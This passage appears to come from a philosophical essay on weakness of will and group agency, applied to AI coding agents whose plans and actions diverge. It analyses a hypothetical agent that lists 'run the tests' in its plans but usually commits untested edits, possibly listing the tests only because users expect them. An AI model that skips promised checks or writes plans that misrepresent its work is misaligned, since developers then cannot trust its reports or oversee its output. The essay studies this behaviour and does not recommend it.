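Some critics of Arpaly hold that anyone who acts against their own conclusion has reasoned badly, even if things turn out well. They could accept that Emily was right to quit and still criticize how she came to do it. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) suggests instead that Arpaly mistakes an incomplete, provisional commitment to principles for an unreflective response to reasons.

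Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is akratic. He found that Twain, in a version for public readings, added lines in which Huck can no longer tell whether he is doing right or wrong. If so, Huck breaks a resolution but has no settled judgment to act against. Holton accepts that people can reliably do something without knowing it. Most cyclists, for example, don't know that they start a turn by briefly steering the other way. But he thinks that Huck would notice how he treats Jim, and that this would give Huck a reason to doubt what he had learned about slavery.

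Asking copies of the parser agent which action would be best can also reveal this kind of uncertainty. If half favour testing and half don't, the agent probably has no settled judgment for its commit to go against.

### More than one agent

A company can adopt a policy that all its members reject. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines an employee-owned firm whose members must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. Each employee will support the sacrifice only if they think the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

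| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's views are consistent, but the majority's are inconsistent because a majority accepts each of the three reasons for the sacrifice and nobody accepts the sacrifice itself. If the employees vote on the reasons and act on what follows from them, they will give up the pay rise against everyone's wishes. If they vote on the conclusion, their decision will contradict the reasons the majority accepts. Christian List and Pettit have proved a more general result of this kind. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose have to keep their judgments consistent over time, even if this means overriding their members, and that groups that do so are agents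 in their own right.

Suppose the firm adopts the sacrifice and the employees go on claiming the pay rise. The firm's conduct departs from its declared policy, although each employee is doing what they have thought best all along. A layered agent could be in this position if its planner works from the project's written rules and its executor works from the file it is handling. Pettit's essay *Akrasia, collective and individual* treats akrasia in both groups and individuals as a "constitutional disorder", a failure of the parts to form a unified agent.

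In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit discusses systems where it makes sense to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. His test is Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting how something will behave by assuming it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. This works well for an ant colony and badly for a crowd in a shopping mall. Kulveit also treats parts of a single human mind as agents, so it doesn't matter much that a planner and an executor often share one neural network.

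He thinks researchers still lack a good mathematical theory of such systems, one that describes the whole and the parts in the same terms and allows for conflicts between levels. A reviewer of his post proposed a simple model in which a choice shows intent if some combination of goals and beliefs would make it the single best choice. In one example, two players each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. If both toss, each player's choice can show intent, because a player who wants to match the other, and expects the other to avoid matching any fixed choice, does best by tossing. But the pair's joint choice produces all four combinations with equal probability. Whatever the pair wanted, it could do at least as well by picking its favourite combination, so the pair shows no intent. A planner and an executor could similarly each pursue a goal without sharing one that they pursue together.

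The best evidence that the planner and executor are two agents would be that each adapts to pursue its own aim. A planner whose test step keeps failing might start putting the exact command earlier in the plan, or ask the developer for a rule that blocks untested commits. An executor that aims to save steps should also do so when paired with a different planner. If the planner writes the same four lines whatever the executor does, that suggests it isn't a second agent.

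"One akratic agent" and "two agents in conflict" may often describe the same facts. Jeff Sebo argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) that people whose beliefs and desires differ between contexts can rationally do what is best for "the part of me currently in control", even when they think something else is best for themselves as a whole. Agolli points out that the problem of deciding which of two conflicting states to correct is the same whether we call them two attitudes of one agent or the outputs of two processes. A double dissociation would show that the plan and the action have separate sources, but one person's attitudes can also have separate sources. The choice of description matters more when the parts can be separated, for example if the developer can replace the executor and keep the planner.

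### Acting without self-government

Bratman thinks plans do more than organize action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency describes his idea of *self-governing policies*, which determine which of a person's desires count as reasons when they deliberate. Someone might have a policy of giving no weight to their desire to win arguments. These policies also help make a person the same agent over time, and Bratman argues that this gives the policies the authority to "speak for the agent". If an agent's policies never affect what it does, they lack this authority, and the agent lacks this kind of self-government.

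Christine Korsgaard reaches a similar view from Kant's philosophy. She holds that people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles. Animals act too, but instincts play the role for them that principles play for people. Tamar Schapiro, another Kantian, describes weak-willed people as abandoning their role as deliberators and letting an "inner animal" take over. She thinks this is always a kind of bad faith, because people can never really be only that animal. A language agent might be only that animal, in the sense that it may have no deliberator in the first place.

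Something can be an agent without planning. Chai and Railton give the example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. They see little reason to deny that it is a limited agent. A language agent that can't follow its plans may be a limited agent too, though its fluent plans would make it look more capable than it is.

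Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, raise a more general doubt about language agents. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, recognizably the same within and across sessions, and reasonably consistent. They think language models make this hard, partly because of the instability that worried Goldstein and Levinstein. A model also keeps no record of its own between requests, so the agent's continuity depends on the text someone puts back into its prompt.

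These are real problems, but more for the model than for the whole system. Perrier and Bennett accept that a corporation, which has no body, can meet their conditions through stable institutions such as the law. A harness that stores an agent's plans and enforces them could provide similar stability for a language model. If the developer wrote all the rules, though, it is less clear that the agent would be governing itself.

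Another reply draws on Mele's argument that people who act on motives they disown still take part in the action, though defectively. By that standard, skipping the tests was the agent's own action, even if its part in it was defective.

The parser agent reproduces bugs and edits the parser as planned, so it may have some self-government, unless it would have done both without a plan. If it generally lacked self-government, it would depart from its plans in many kinds of step, and rewording the plan, raising the stakes or pointing out the gap would make no difference. If it departs from the plan only on the tests, and corrects itself when someone notices, akrasia is the better description. There's no sharp boundary between the two, because an akratic agent fails to govern itself on a particular occasion, and an agent that fails often enough in enough kinds of step has little self-government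 left.

### Whatever predicts best

Dennett would ask which description best predicts the agent's whole pattern of behaviour, including its plans, its commits and what it does when someone questions it. Kulveit borrows three stances from him. The intentional stance predicts what a system will do from its beliefs and goals, and the other two predict it from the laws of physics or from how its designers built it to work. If the rule "skips tests after edits of under ten lines" predicted the parser agent's commits as well as any other description, we could predict them without mentioning its beliefs or goals.

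Suppose that the rule isn't good enough, and compare three descriptions:

- The agent wants tested code but gives in to a wish to finish quickly.
- It doesn't care about testing small edits, and lists the tests because users expect to see them.
- It has a part that wants tested code and a part that wants to finish quickly.

The description that mentions users predicts that the agent will drop the line if it learns that nobody will read the plan. The other two predict that the agent will keep the line. A developer can test this, so the difference is real. But those other two descriptions, one about giving in and one about two parts, may make the same predictions in every situation. If they do, Dennett's approach implies that there is no further question about which is true.

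Most defenders of the standard theory of action disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because they, like the representationalists, require the right internal states. Jiang and colleagues' robots give this view some support, since probes showed that the robots had registered instructions they usually did not follow in their movements. A follower of Dennett could reply that the probe results are useful because they help predict something else, such as how the robots would respond to retraining.

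No single experiment could favour Dennett's view over all the others, because it is a view about what makes any of them correct. It would become more convincing if developers kept finding that supposedly rival descriptions of an agent lead to the same predictions, and less convincing if two agents behaved alike in every test but their internal workings still gave researchers a good reason to say that only one of them wanted tested code.

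### Relying on a plan

People who use an AI agent may rely on its plan as a *forecast* of what it will do, a *commitment* they can hold it to, or an *explanation* of what it did. A plan can work for one of these uses but not another.

For small bugs, the line "run the tests" in the parser agent's plan is useless for predicting whether the agent will test. It is wrong 90% of the time, and because it appears in every plan, it can't be used to pick out the ten sessions in which the agent does test. The length of the edit is a much better predictor. A plan that varies can be informative even if the agent often ignores it. If an agent tests in 40% of the sessions where its plan lists tests and 5% of those where it doesn't, reading the plan helps predict whether the agent will test.

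A plan can be a poor forecast of what an agent does and still work as a commitment, just as a person who breaks a promise still made it. It matters more whether the agent treats the plan as a standard that its actions ought to meet. If an agent skips tests it planned to run, but runs them whenever someone points out the gap, it treats the plan that way, at least in practice. Keshet would deny that this is a real commitment, on the grounds that the words mean nothing to the model, but a developer may only need the agent to correct its actions.

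According to Pettit's later *Five elements of group agency* (2023), a group becomes able to make and honour commitments when its members go along with the guidance of an authorized spokesperson or a constructed voice. By analogy, this suggests that a layered agent's planner can commit the whole agent only if the executor is normally guided by the plan. Otherwise the planner is like an employee who promises customers a refund that the company has never agreed to pay.

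Training can make a plan a better forecast of what the agent will do while stopping it from being a commitment. Agolli describes a rule called the *echo*, which changes an agent's assessment of its own conclusions to match whatever conclusions it keeps. The equivalent here would be to train the planner to describe what the executor is going to do anyway. Plans and actions would then match almost perfectly, and the developer would know in advance which commits to expect. But the developer could no longer use the plan to show that the agent had done something wrong, because if the executor habitually skipped the tests, the planner would leave them out of the plan.

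A plan explains an action only if the agent acted because of the plan. SWE-agent still followed much of the same workflow after Liu and colleagues deleted its plan, so a plan listing that workflow would have predicted many of its actions but explained few of them. A plan can also explain an action it didn't predict, as when a line about running tests makes the agent edit more carefully even though it never runs them.

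A lasting gap could also help people decide which work to check. In Agolli's numerical example, 44 of the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps against its own assessment are badly founded, compared with one of the 39 that its assessment supports. A reviewer with limited time should start with the 101. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that departures from a plan did not predict which code developers later changed or removed. Before checking only the parser agent's untested commits, a developer should therefore find out whether they break more often.
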